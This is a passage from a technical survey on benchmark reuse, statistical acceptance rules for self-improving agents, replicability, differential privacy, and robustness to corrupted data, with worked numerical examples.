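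In the table, a false winner is a final router that ranks first on the reused data but not on held-out data. The score gap is the 90th percentile, over 250 trials, of each trial's largest error in the published best score.

| Benchmark | False winners, all criteria | False winners, average only | Score gap, all criteria | Score gap, average only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93.2% | 56.0% | 6.4 points | 3.9 points |
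| LiveBench | 88.4% | 76.0% | 10.5 points | 7.2 points |
| HELM Lite | 99.2% | 0.8% | 4.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61.2% | 11.9 points | 3.5 points |

The average-only leaderboard also often had false winners, partly because it published every new record, however small. On HELM Capabilities, requiring an improvement of more than 0.5 points cut its rate of false winners to 8.4%, but the rate for the leaderboard with all criteria was still 66.8%. These were deliberate attacks with 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks. How often ordinary development exploits the same weakness is an open question.

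### Tuning directly on the test set

Textbooks forbid choosing a model's settings by its test score. Fregonara and colleagues measured the harm of doing so by training 36,000 models on two image or signal datasets and three language tasks. In each run, they tried 30 random choices of settings, such as learning rate and starting seed, and compared the choice with the best validation score to the one with the best test score.

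Choosing settings on the test set raised the reported accuracy in every combination of model type and dataset. The average gain was 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 to 1.6 points on a paraphrase recognition task. In 48% of CIFAR-10 runs, both methods picked the same settings. When every model was tuned on the test set, rankings stayed the same on three datasets, and on each of the other two, two neighbouring models with nearly equal scores swapped places.

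This was a mild test of reuse. The 30 settings were random and did not depend on earlier scores, so the test set only determined which of the 30 was chosen, which is about five bits of information. A research community that reacts to published scores for years could extract much more information from the test set.

Reusing a benchmark can also mislead an agent that makes no unusual effort to cheat. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had coding agents write programs to play games. In one dungeon game, agents ended 91 sessions themselves, 65 of them without a final test on any new game instance. Huang and Xiao then paused sessions and continued each in two copies, one with the old validation instances and one with fresh ones. Of the twelve pairs started with Claude Fable 5, nine were completed, and in all nine the copy with fresh instances produced a better program, by 12.4 points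 on average. Two other models showed no clear benefit, perhaps because one was already near the maximum score and the other rarely used the validation tool.

### Stability or compression

For ordinary benchmark use, the evidence favors the compression explanation. Agents' successful strategies fit into short prompts, one-bit feedback was enough to find them, and choosing among a few settings did little harm. The router attacks are also consistent with this explanation, because the final router depends on which of thousands of random routers the attacker kept, and that selection would be hard to describe briefly.

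These benchmarks normally publish scores without noise, so differential privacy can't explain why they held up. None of these experiments measured stability directly, which would mean replacing a test record and checking whether the research went differently. The case for stability comes mainly from theory about what a leaderboard could do against a determined attacker. For example, Allouah and Duchi's mechanism adds noise to its comparisons and published scores. The number of test records it needs grows with the square root of the number of new best scores, whereas a bound based on counting messages would grow in direct proportion.

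The two explanations overlap, because a short message can carry little information about the sample that produced it and so has low max-information, which is itself a form of stability. Another possible explanation is that competing models make very similar predictions, as Horia Mania and colleagues observed in 2019, so there are fewer real differences that could be overstated on a test set.

Both explanations concern whether a test score would stay about the same on new records scored the same way. Neither shows that the benchmark measures the right thing, and scores can be perfectly reproducible even when the objective is misspecified.

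### Which self-improvements to accept

Some agents try to improve themselves by rewriting their own prompts, tools or code and keeping changes that score better on a benchmark. If they reuse the benchmark, they may keep changes that only fit its particular tasks. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, propose a rule called REUSE that controls this risk by counting messages:

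1. The agent proposes K changes, based on separate development data and on earlier decisions.
2. REUSE compares each changed system with the current one on the same n evaluation tasks.
3. It looks only at tasks where one system passes and the other fails, and computes how likely the changed system's number of wins would be if each were a fair coin toss.
4. If this probability is below a strict limit for at least one change, REUSE accepts the change with the largest measured gain among those that pass.
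5. The agent learns which change REUSE accepted, if any, but sees no scores.

The limit comes from an error budget. In round t, after p accepted changes, each comparison receives

δ = α / [t(t+1) · (p+1)(p+2) · C(t−1, p) · K^(p+1)],

where α is the total error allowed and C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds had an accepted change. There are C(t−1, p) · K^p possible decision histories at this point, and each leads to K comparisons. Once the history is fixed, the proposed changes do not depend on the evaluation set, so each comparison is an ordinary valid test. Adding up the budgets over all histories, rounds and comparisons gives at most α. With α = 0.05, there is therefore at least a 95% chance that every change accepted during the whole run is a true improvement on the population of tasks. Part of each budget pays for a lower bound on the total improvement.

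The limit becomes very strict. With K = 8, in round 100 after three accepted changes, δ is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. If half of δ is allotted to the test and the two systems differ on 200 tasks, the changed system must win 157 of them, compared with 113 for a single test at the 5% level.

Sun and colleagues tested the rule on one task, predicting forest cover from map data. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier, and the researchers repeated this process 30 times. With 2,000 evaluation records, always taking the best-scoring improvement led to 75 false acceptances, about 19% of its acceptances, while REUSE made none. The final systems were almost equally good, with true gains of 7.02 points with REUSE and 7.04 without it, so the main benefit of REUSE in this experiment was knowing which changes had helped.

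The results don't show that the correction for adaptivity was necessary. A simpler rule that ignores adaptivity and splits the 5% equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons also made no false acceptances. It gained only 2.35 points with 2,000 records, but 6.90 with 10,000. REUSE probably did better with 2,000 records because it uses more of its budget early. In round 1, its budget for each comparison is 50 times larger than the simpler rule's.

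Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, accept a weaker guarantee to let more improvements through. Their rule, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that reduce performance by at least a chosen tolerance. They tested it on question answering and programming with two language models, setting the limit at 30% and the tolerance at 10 points. On average, 2.8% of the changes TRUST accepted failed to improve performance, compared with 45.6% when the agent accepted any higher validation score. The average final gain was 24.8 points with TRUST and 23.6 with the simpler rule. But the guarantee assumes a known upper limit on the bias from reusing validation records, and they leave open how to find that limit from data. REUSE doesn't need this assumption, because it counts the possible histories.

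*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for arbitrary programs, no procedure that always finishes can both reject every change that isn't an improvement and find an improvement whenever one is available. Exhaustive simulation can do both if the number of proposals and the length of each evaluation are bounded. A finite sample of tasks still forces a statistical trade-off between the two, and REUSE will miss more small improvements as a run gets longer and its error budget shrinks.

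## Replicability and the theorems that link the definitions

The methods in the last two sections help analysts draw conclusions from one sample that hold for the whole population. Another way to check a conclusion is to repeat the analysis on a new sample. In 2012, researchers reported that the biotechnology company Amgen had been able to replicate only 6 of 53 landmark studies in cancer and blood research. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, turned this kind of check into a requirement on algorithms. An algorithm A is ρ-replicable if, for every population,

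P(A(S; r) ≠ A(S′; r)) ≤ ρ,

where S and S′ are independent samples of n records and both runs use the same string r of random bits. If one team publishes its code and random bits, a second team that runs the code on new data will get the identical output with probability at least 1 − ρ. Impagliazzo and colleagues first called this property reproducibility. They later changed the name, because that word usually means getting the same result from the same data.

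### Rounding to a shifted grid

Two samples rarely have exactly the same mean. Rounding to a fixed grid helps, but if the population mean lies on the border between two grid intervals, the runs still disagree about half the time. Impagliazzo and colleagues avoid this by shifting the grid at random. For values between 0 and 1, such an algorithm could work as follows:

1. Compute the sample mean.
2. Use the random bits to pick a number between 0 and 0.1, and draw grid lines there and at every 0.1 above it.
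3. Return the midpoint of the interval that contains the sample mean.

If the two means are 0.612 and 0.617 and the grid has lines at 0.53 and 0.63, both runs return 0.58. If there is a line at 0.615, the runs return 0.565 and 0.665. If each run chose its own shift, they would almost never agree.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the sample mean of 166,000 records is within 0.004 of the population mean with probability 99%. The sample means of both runs are that close with probability at least 98%, and they are then at most 0.008 apart. A grid line falls between them with probability at most 0.008/0.1, or 8%. The runs therefore disagree with probability at most 2% + 8% = 10%, so ρ = 0.1. The midpoint each run returns is at most 0.05 from its sample mean, so each answer is within 0.054 of the population mean with probability 99%.

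Without replicability, about 910 records would give the same accuracy. The number of records needed for replicability grows as 1/ρ², and Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that this growth is unavoidable even for deciding whether a coin lands heads with probability above 1/2 + τ or below 1/2 − τ. If r is fixed and the probability of heads rises from one limit to the other, the answer has to switch somewhere, and within about 1/√n of that point two samples of n tosses often give different answers. This zone takes up about 1/(τ√n) of the range, so for some coin the two runs disagree at least that often. Keeping the probability of disagreement below ρ therefore takes at least about 1/(τ²ρ²) tosses.

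Replicability is easier to test than differential privacy, because a privacy audit has to find the worst pair of neighbouring datasets. If 100 pairs of runs on fresh data all agree, then ρ is at most about 3%, with 95% confidence, for the population that supplied the data. The definition, however, requires the bound to hold for every population.

### Three definitions that compare distributions

Three related definitions also concern whole samples, but they compare probabilities instead of single outputs. S and S′ are again independent samples from the same population D.

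- **Total-variation stability:** the total variation distance between the distributions A(S) and A(S′) is at most ρ on average.
- **Perfect generalization:** for every D there is a reference distribution Q such that, with probability at least 1 − β over S, every set E of outputs satisfies e^(−ε) · (Q(E) − δ) ≤ P(A(S) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · Q(E) + δ. The one-way version keeps only the upper bound.
- **Bounded max-information:** every set E of pairs satisfies P((A(S), S) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P((A(S), S′) ∈ E) + δ.

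Two algorithms from the discussion of privacy audits show how much it matters whether a definition covers one record in any dataset or all the records in a typical sample. Name and Shame, which publishes one random record, is differentially private with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. It fails all three definitions when the population has very many possible records, because the published record is always in the sample it came from and almost never in a fresh one. All or Nothing publishes the entire dataset with probability 1% and otherwise nothing. It is 0.01-replicable, since runs with the same random bits disagree only when both publish, but it isn't differentially private for any finite ε and any δ below 0.01.

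In *Statistical Indistinguishability of Learning Algorithms*, Kalavasis, Moran and colleagues (2023) distinguish their total-variation condition from an older one that compares neighbouring datasets, which differ by one replaced record. Any algorithm can easily meet the older condition if it is run on a small random part of the data, because the replaced record is then seldom used.

They also point out that replicability depends on how an algorithm uses its random bits. Suppose one algorithm returns its first random bit, and another does the same but flips the bit whenever the first record in the sample is a 1. Both return 0 or 1 with equal probability on every dataset, so they are equivalent under the other definitions. But when two runs on independent samples share their random bits, the first algorithm always gives the same answer, while the second gives different answers half the time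 if half the population are 1s.

### From privacy to replicability and back

Bun and colleagues proved that differential privacy, bounded max-information, perfect generalization and replicability form a cycle, in which an algorithm that satisfies one can be converted into an algorithm for the same task that satisfies the next. A task here is any problem that assigns each population a set of acceptable outputs, such as estimating a mean or learning a classifier.

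The cycle starts with a differentially private algorithm. Replacing all n records could change the probability of an output by a factor of e^(nε), by group privacy. For random samples, though, some records make the output more likely and others less likely, so the exponent is usually nearer ε√n. Ryan Rogers and colleagues used this cancellation in 2016 to bound max-information. The bound is small when ε is below about ρ/√n and δ is much smaller than ε/n². (Name and Shame has a far larger δ.)

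Most private algorithms have a larger ε, such as 1. Running one on n records chosen at random from m lowers its ε to about n/m. This has to be at most ρ/√m, so m must be at least about n²/ρ². For constant ρ, a private algorithm that needs 1,000 records therefore needs about a million to be made replicable this way, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Going from max-information to one-way perfect generalization takes no extra data. The reference Q is the output distribution on a fresh random sample. Call an output bad for a sample if it is more than e^(2ε) times as likely on that sample as under Q, and let b be the probability that an output is bad for its own sample. An output is bad for an unrelated sample with probability at most e^(−2ε) · b. The definition of max-information then gives

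b ≤ e^ε · e^(−2ε) · b + δ, so b ≤ δ/(1 − e^(−ε)).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.000001, b is at most about 0.0001, so for at least 99% of samples, bad outputs have a total probability of at most 1%. For each of those samples, the output distribution is within e^0.02 − 1 + 0.01, or about 0.03, of the reference distribution in total variation distance. The output distributions for any two of those samples are therefore within about 0.06 of each other.

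Correlated sampling makes two runs with similar output distributions likely to return the same output. Both runs read the same random list of candidates, each with a possible output y and a height between 0 and 1. A run returns the y of the first candidate whose height is below the probability of y on that run's sample. This leaves the distribution of outputs on each dataset unchanged.

Suppose the two runs have distributions P and P′ at total variation distance d. The chance that at least one run accepts a given candidate is proportional to the sum of max(P(y), P′(y)) over all y, which is 1 + d. The chance that exactly one accepts it is proportional to the sum of |P(y) − P′(y)|, which is 2d. The runs can disagree only if the first candidate that either accepts is rejected by the other, so they disagree with probability at most 2d/(1 + d). For d = 0.06 this is 11%. Adding 2% for unusual samples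 gives a ρ of about 0.13.

The candidate list requires a finite set of possible outputs, because there is no uniform distribution over a countably infinite set. Rounding often makes the set finite. Kalavasis and colleagues relaxed the condition to a countable set of possible records. They draw candidates from a fixed mixture of the output distributions on all possible datasets, so the candidates don't depend on the actual data. Speed is a more serious problem, because with 2^100 possible outputs, a run has to read about 2^100 candidates on average and needs the exact probability of each.

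The last step turns a replicable algorithm into a private one:

1. Draw a few random strings.
2. For each string, run the algorithm on many separate samples.
3. Return one of the commonest outputs, chosen by a differentially private selection rule.

If ρ is 0.01, most random strings have one output that nearly every sample produces. Replacing a record affects one run and so changes only one vote. The selection rule returns an output with at most about log(1/δ)/ε fewer votes than the winner, so the number of runs has to be a few times larger than that gap. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001, the gap is about 14 votes.

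| Step | Records needed, starting from n | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy to max-information | about n² | very small δ |
| Max-information to one-way perfect generalization | n | none |
| Perfect generalization to replicability | n | finite outputs, and possibly exponential time |
| Replicability to differential privacy | about n · log(1/δ)/ε | none |

The last step can also protect people who contribute many records. If every person has enough records from the same population, each run can use one person's data, and replacing all of that data changes only one vote. Ghazi, Kumar and Manurangsi used this idea for learning classifiers, and Bun and colleagues extended it to any task that a private algorithm with finitely many outputs can solve.

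### Weak equivalence

These conversions build new algorithms, so they connect problems rather than individual programs. Moran and colleagues call two definitions weakly equivalent if the same classes of functions can be learned under both. An algorithm learns a class if, on every population labelled by an unknown function in the class, its expected error approaches zero as it receives more examples.

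The private mean from the section on differential privacy shows why this doesn't make a private algorithm replicable. It adds Laplace noise of scale 1 to the mean of 1,000 values between 0 and 100, so ε = 0.1. If two runs on different samples use the same noise, their answers differ by exactly as much as their sample means, so the answers almost never match.

Correlated sampling helps once the answers are limited to a range and rounded to two decimals. With a standard deviation of 20, two sample means typically differ by about 0.9. The noisy distributions are then 0.36 apart in total variation distance, and the runs may disagree up to 53% of the time. With 100,000 values and the same noise, ε is 0.001, the means differ by about 0.09, and the runs may disagree at most 8% of the time. Making this algorithm replicable therefore takes both a different use of random bits and a much smaller ε.

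In the family of definitions whose reference distribution may depend on the population, Moran and colleagues list the following as weakly equivalent:

- approximate differential privacy
- stability measured by mutual information between sample and output
- global stability, which requires a single output to appear with at least some fixed probability, without shared random bits
- total-variation stability and replicability, if the set of possible records is countable
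- one-way perfect generalization and max-information, if that set is finite

Kalavasis and colleagues proved the link between replicability and approximate privacy for any set of records. A class is learnable under these definitions exactly when its Littlestone dimension, a quantity from online learning theory, is finite.

The other family requires one reference for all populations. It contains pure differential privacy and several definitions based on a divergence between the output distribution and the reference. One of these uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of an output. A classical result, the PAC-Bayes theorem, shows why this matters for generalization. With probability at least 1 − p, the average gap is at most

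√((KL + ln(n/p)) / (2(n − 1))).

With 10,000 records, a divergence of 20 and p = 0.05, the gap is at most 4 percentage points.

A simple task outside classification shows what a fixed reference rules out. The task is to name the value that makes up 90% of a population when there are infinitely many possible values. The most common value in a sample is almost always the right one, so two samples lead to the same answer. But no purely private algorithm can do this for every value. Its output distribution on a fixed dataset acts as a reference, and that distribution must give some value v a probability below e^(−nε)/100. By group privacy, the algorithm then returns v with probability below 1% on every other dataset, including one that consists only of v. Approximate privacy avoids this limit because of its δ term.

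### Where the costs separate

Suppose a survey asks d yes-or-no questions, and we want to estimate every population frequency to within a fixed error. With no stability condition, about log d records are enough. Differential privacy requires about √d, and Bun and colleagues proved that replicability requires about d. For 10,000 questions, the numbers are roughly 9, 100 and 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. So no general method for converting private algorithms into replicable ones can avoid a quadratic increase in sample size.

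The lower bounds use a method called fingerprinting, which draws the true frequencies at random and scores each record by how closely its answers track the published frequencies. If the published frequencies are accurate, the scores of the n records in the sample add up to about d. An unrelated record's score is random noise of about √d, and the total for n unrelated records is noise of about √(nd). Differential privacy requires each record in the sample to score much like an unrelated one, so the average score, d/n, can't be much above √d, and n must be at least about √d. Perfect generalization requires the whole sample to score much like a fresh one, so d can't be much above √(nd), and n must be at least about d. The same bound applies to replicability, because a replicable algorithm can be made perfectly generalizing with a sample size that grows only logarithmically in 1/δ.

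Some problems have no such gap between replicable and ordinary learning. If a finite class contains a perfect classifier, a replicable learner can reach error α with about 1/α records, the same dependence on α as in ordinary learning. The learner picks an error threshold at random, then randomly picks a classifier whose error on the sample is below that threshold.

Computing time separates the definitions more sharply. Bun and colleagues constructed a task from public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a bit but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Every record is a random encryption of the same unknown bit, and the task is to output any encryption of that bit. A private algorithm can pick a record at random and re-randomize it, which turns it into a fresh encryption of the same bit. An efficient replicable algorithm would let an attacker break the encryption:

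1. Encrypt 0 many times, run the algorithm on the results, and note its output.
2. Do the same for 1, using the same random bits.
3. Re-randomize an unknown message many times and run the algorithm on those copies.
4. See which of the two noted outputs it returns.

The result assumes that secure public-key encryption with re-randomization exists. Some cryptographic assumption is necessary, because correlated sampling would always be efficient if there were no one-way functions.

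This task is artificial, but recent work narrows the gap on a more natural problem. In parity learning, each label indicates whether the number of ones among a hidden set of attributes is odd or even. Efficient private algorithms for this problem were already known, but efficient replicable learners for arbitrary populations existed only for problems that can be solved from estimated averages, which reveal almost nothing about a parity. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (Noivirt, Sorrell and Tsfadia, 2026) gave the first efficient replicable algorithm for learning parities over every population, provided the labels contain no errors.

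The usual method treats the labels as a system of linear equations and solves it, but rare records make this unstable. If a record that adds a new equation has probability 1/n, a sample of n records misses it 37% of the time, so two samples give different systems about 47% of the time. Noivirt and colleagues repeatedly remove sets of linearly independent records and count how many of these sets span each subspace. They keep the subspaces whose count exceeds a random threshold, take the largest, and ignore the few records outside it. Shared random bits then pick one solution. The random threshold has the same role as the shifted grid, since it rarely falls between the counts from two samples.

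### Many replicable analyses at once

Suppose k problems each have a replicable algorithm that uses n records. If the algorithms are run separately, their chances of disagreement add up. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) notes that the standard correction for rounding is to run each algorithm with a disagreement probability of ρ/k, which keeps the total at or below ρ. Since the number of records needed grows as 1/ρ², this takes about nk² records. Converting to differential privacy and back takes about n²k records.

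Banihashem, Bateni and colleagues (2026), in *Replicable Composition*, reduced the number of records needed to about nk, which is nearly optimal. For 100 problems that need 1,000 records each, the two earlier methods take about 10 million and 100 million records, and the new one takes about 100,000, ignoring logarithmic factors. The new method first makes each algorithm perfectly generalizing with parameter ε = ρ/√k, which takes about n/ε² = nk/ρ² records. As with differential privacy, the combined parameter grows only with the square root of k, so it is about ρ. Correlated sampling then chooses all k answers together. Two runs that disagree may therefore disagree on many answers at once, which leaves more pairs of runs in complete agreement.

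This works only if all the problems are known in advance. Banihashem and colleagues proved that about nk² records are necessary when each problem may depend on earlier answers, because the algorithm then has to commit to one answer before it receives the next problem. Differential privacy avoids this increase because its square-root composition rule also holds for adaptively chosen problems.

### Axioms for differential privacy

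Differential privacy protects a record even from someone who knows all the others. Since such attackers are rare, several researchers have proposed weaker definitions that protect only typical datasets. Blanc, Pires and Pitassi (2025), in *Differential privacy from axioms*, asked whether any of them could make substantially more tasks possible. They consider every rule that assigns a privacy level to each algorithm, with lower levels meaning more privacy and levels up to 1 counting as private, and they propose four axioms:

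- **Preprocessing:** reordering the records, or replacing their values by a fixed rule before the algorithm runs, doesn't make privacy worse.
- **No blatant leaks:** if an attacker can recover 90% of a dataset on average from the output, when no record was guessable in advance, the algorithm isn't private.
- **Strong composition:** running k algorithms at level ε gives a level of about ε · k^c, for some c below 1.
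- **Scaling:** with k times as much data, some algorithm solves the same task at a level about k times lower.

Approximate differential privacy satisfies all four conditions if one combines ε and δ into a single number. Conversely, if an algorithm is private under a rule that satisfies them, some differentially private algorithm solves the same tasks with polynomially more records.

The proof uses total-variation stability. If an algorithm is not stable in this sense, its output reveals something about which sample it was given. When the possible records are randomly relabelled before each run, each run reveals something different about the sample, and roughly n log n runs together reveal almost the whole dataset. By the preprocessing axiom, each run is as private as the original algorithm. If the original's privacy parameter were small enough, strong composition would make the combined runs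 private, which contradicts the ban on blatant leaks. The scaling axiom lets any private algorithm reach a parameter that small by using more data, so the scaled algorithm must be stable. Private selection among repeated runs then makes it differentially private.

Each axiom is necessary. Without the rule about reordering, for example, an algorithm that publishes the first half of its dataset could count as perfectly private. Strong composition is the most debatable axiom. If it is replaced by a weaker rule under which privacy levels simply add up, publishing half of the data can again count as private, but some of the proposed average-case definitions also satisfy only this weaker rule. Strong composition may be unnecessary for a single release, but it matters far more for DP-SGD, which combines thousands of noisy steps.

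"Polynomially more" can also mean many more records. With c = 1/2 and a large enough set of possible records, the conversion takes about n² records, but the general bound grows at least as fast as n⁶. The conversion may also take far more computing time. Although pure differential privacy is the stricter definition, the theorem does not cover it because it lacks strong composition.

### Replicability for most predictions

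Exact replicability is impossible for some simple problems. One is learning a threshold, where every number above an unknown cutoff has the label 1 and all others have the label 0. When the cutoff can be any real number, no algorithm can learn it replicably for every population. Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye (2026), in *Approximate Replicability in Learning*, studied three weaker requirements for classifiers:

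- **Pointwise replicability:** for any one input fixed in advance, the two classifiers give the same label with probability at least 1 − ρ.
- **Approximate replicability:** with probability at least 1 − ρ, the two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction γ of the population.
- **Semi-replicability:** the outputs are identical with probability at least 1 − ρ, but both runs may also use a shared set of unlabelled records.

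Thresholds are learnable under all three definitions. Approximate replicability takes about 1/γ² + 1/(ρ²α²) records, where α is the allowed excess error. With ρ = 0.1 and α = γ = 0.05, this is about 40,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Under semi-replicability, the shared records reduce the infinitely many possible cutoffs to a short list. For a class that can label at most d points in every possible way, semi-replicability takes about d/α shared records and d²/(ρ²α²) labelled ones. With d = 10 and ρ = α = 0.1, that is about 100 shared records and a million labelled ones.

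The two weaker guarantees, pointwise and approximate replicability, suit different uses. Under a pointwise guarantee, retraining on new data would probably not change the decision for a given loan applicant, but two particular models may still disagree about many other applicants. Neither guarantee supports the conversion to differential privacy, because classifiers with almost the same predictions can store different training data in their weights. All three definitions require shared random bits.

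### Agreement without shared random bits

Companies that train models separately usually don't share random bits. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, ask only that two independently trained models make similar numerical predictions. They measure disagreement by D, the expected squared difference between the predictions f₁ and f₂ on a new input. If M is the mean squared error and f̄ is the average of the two predictions, then

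D = 2 · (M(f₁) + M(f₂) − 2 · M(f̄)).

For example, if the models predict 3 and 5 and the true value is 6, their squared errors are 9 and 1, and the squared error of their average is 4. The formula gives 2 · (9 + 1 − 8) = 4, which is the squared difference between 3 and 5. If averaging two models barely reduces their error, their predictions must be close.

The average of two neural networks with s internal units each is itself a network with 2s units. Let R(s) be the lowest error that any network with s units can reach. If training gets within t of that error, then

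D ≤ 4 · (R(s) − R(2s) + t).

Suppose t is zero and doubling the size would lower the best error from 0.100 to 0.095. Then D is at most 0.02, so the predictions typically differ by at most about 0.14. This holds even if the models are inaccurate and their weights are completely different. Eaton and colleagues proved similar bounds for regression trees and for stacking, which combines many models by linear regression. For gradient boosting, which adds small models one at a time to correct earlier errors, the disagreement after k steps shrinks in proportion to 1/k.

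If the error lies between 0 and 1, it can fall by 0.01 or more in at most 100 doublings. Some size must therefore give good agreement, but in the worst case it could be as large as 2^100. A developer can test a given model size by doubling it and measuring how much the error on held-out data falls. For neural networks, it is harder to verify that training comes close to the best network of its size, since the theorem assumes a search over all architectures and weights. D is an average over the population, so models with a small D can still differ sharply on rare inputs.

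## Robustness to corrupted training data

Replicability concerns two uncorrupted samples from the same population. Real datasets may also contain false records caused by faulty instruments, careless data entry or fraud. Robust statistics, which John Tukey and Peter Huber began to develop in the 1960s, is the study of estimates that stay accurate despite such records.

Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, define robustness as follows. Let μ be a fact about the population, such as its mean. An algorithm A is robust to a corrupted fraction τ, with error α and failure probability p, if with probability at least 1 − p over the honest sample S,

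‖A(S′) − μ‖ ≤ α for every dataset S′ that differs from S in at most τn records.

Because the bound covers every such S′, it holds even against the adversary described earlier, who reads the whole sample before changing any records.

Collecting more records doesn't remove all of the error caused by corrupted data. Suppose a population is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of either 0 or 0.02. Changing about 0.8% of the records is enough to make a sample from one population look like a sample from the other. An adversary who controls 1% of the records can therefore hide which mean is correct, and any estimator will be off by at least 0.01 in one of the two cases.

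Robustness requires accurate answers on typical samples even when some records are corrupted, while differential privacy limits how much the distribution of outputs can change on any dataset. An algorithm can therefore be robust without being private. For example, the median of an odd number of salaries is robust, but it reveals one person's exact salary. However, robust estimators often tolerate a constant fraction of false records, such as 10%, while private algorithms usually hide changes to only a few records.

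Dwork and Lei were the first to connect the two fields. They reasoned that a statistic describes a population only if it doesn't depend on a few participants, and that robust estimators are therefore a good starting point for private ones. Their method, called propose-test-release, works in three steps:

1. Propose a limit on how far one replaced record can move the estimate.
2. Count how many records would have to change before that limit failed, and add noise to the count.
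3. If the noisy count is large enough, release the estimate with noise scaled to the limit. Otherwise, refuse to answer.

The test prevents the leak described earlier, in which the amount of noise added to a median revealed a record. But according to Asi and colleagues, this general method makes the error about 1/ε times as large as necessary.

### From privacy to robustness

Suppose a private algorithm with δ = 0 has an error above α with probability at most p on an honest sample. The answers with errors above α form a set of outputs, so group privacy applies to that set. If an adversary changes k records, the probability of such an answer is at most

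e^(kε) · p.

For k = 1/ε, this is e · p. An algorithm with ε = 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure therefore fails at most 2.7% of the time when ten records are false. When the Laplace mechanism is applied to the mean of 1,000 values between 0 and 100, ten false records can move the mean by at most 1, which is also the scale of the noise it adds at ε = 0.1.

Ten false records are 1% of a sample of 1,000 but 0.001% of a sample of a million, so an algorithm that tolerates a constant fraction must tolerate more false records as the sample grows. To do this, it has to fail extremely rarely on honest data. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022) showed in *Privacy Induces Robustness* that if an ε-differentially private algorithm fails with probability p on honest data, it fails with probability at most √p when up to ln(1/p)/(2ε) records are false. By this argument, tolerating 100 false records out of 10,000 at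 ε = 1 requires a p of about e^(−200), or 10^(−87).

Running a randomized algorithm many times and combining the results, the usual way to make it more reliable, doesn't increase the number of false records that the argument allows, because each run weakens the privacy guarantee. With m runs, the failure probability falls to about e^(−cm) for some constant c, but the total privacy parameter rises to mε. The number of false records allowed is then cm/(2mε) = c/(2ε), which doesn't depend on m.

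Better algorithms avoid this problem. For a normal distribution, the best private estimators of the mean need only about ln(1/p)/(αε) records to keep the probability of failure due to their own random choices at most p. If the number of records n is about this large, ln(1/p)/(εn) is about α, so an estimator with error α tolerates a corrupted fraction of order α, which is the most any estimator with that error can tolerate, up to a constant factor. Georgiev and Hopkins conclude that optimal private algorithms for many basic statistical problems are automatically robust.

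The argument works only if δ is zero or extremely small. The δ terms add at most e^(kε) · kδ to the bound on the failure probability. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001, this is about 0.22 when k = 10. When k = 12 it exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

The same connection shows that some problems are computationally hard to solve privately. Suppose a mean has a million coordinates, at most 100 of them nonzero. Ignoring constants, about 1,400 records are enough to estimate it privately if computing time is unlimited. If a conjecture related to finding hidden groups in random graphs is true, efficient robust algorithms need about 10,000. An efficient private algorithm that almost never failed would be robust, so it would need about 10,000 too.

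Parity learning gives a second example. Efficient private learners exist when all the labels are correct, but a sufficiently reliable one would also tolerate wrong labels. Finding a good parity when some labels are wrong is NP-hard. Georgiev and Hopkins used this to prove that efficient private learners cannot be as reliable as slow ones at the same sample size, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most theorists believe they are not.

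### The inverse-sensitivity mechanism

Going from robustness to privacy requires a new algorithm, because a robust estimator may use no random bits at all. The inverse-sensitivity mechanism gives each possible answer t a score:

len(S; t) = the smallest number of records in S that must change for the robust estimator to return t.

It then picks an answer t at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε · len(S; t)/2). The robust estimate has a score of 0, so it is the most likely answer.

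For example, the list 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 has a median of 5, and the possible answers are the whole numbers from 0 to 10. For the median to be 8, at most three values may lie below 8. Five values do, so two have to change, which gives 8 a score of 2. With ε = 1, its weight is e^(−1), or 0.37. The weights of all eleven answers add up to 4.26, so the mechanism returns 8 with probability 8.6%.

| Answer | Records to change | Probability of each |
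|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 23.5% |
| 4, 6 | 1 | 14.2% |
| 3, 7, 8 | 2 | 8.6% |
| 1, 2, 9 | 3 | 5.2% |
| 0, 10 | 4 | 3.2% |

Replacing the 5 with a 10 changes the median to 6 and lowers the probability of the answer 5 from 23.5% to 12.2%, a factor of 1.9. No other answer's probability changes by a larger factor, and the limit for ε = 1 is a factor of e, about 2.7.

*Beyond Global Sensitivity via Inverse Sensitivity*, an explanatory article, gives a short proof that the limit holds for any estimator and any dataset. Suppose S and S′ differ in one record, and changing m records of S makes the estimator return t. Restoring the differing record turns S′ into S, and the same m changes then make the estimator return t, so t has a score of at most m + 1 on S′. Each score therefore changes by at most 1. This changes each weight, and the sum of the weights, by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so each probability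 changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

Seven records are too few for a useful private answer. With 1,001 values spaced evenly from 0 to 100, the median is 50, and changing one record can move it by 0.1. At ε = 1, the mechanism's answer has a 96% probability of being within 0.6 of 50. Laplace noise scaled to the worst case, in which one record moves the median by 100, would usually shift the answer by tens of units.

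On unusual data, the mechanism stays private but loses accuracy. In a dataset of 51 zeros and 50 hundreds, changing one record can move the median to any value from 0 to 100. If the possible answers are the whole numbers in that range, the mechanism returns the true median, 0, only 1.6% of the time. With 52 zeros and 49 hundreds, it does so 2.6% of the time, so an observer learns very little about which dataset produced the answer.

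### Why robustness makes the private answer accurate

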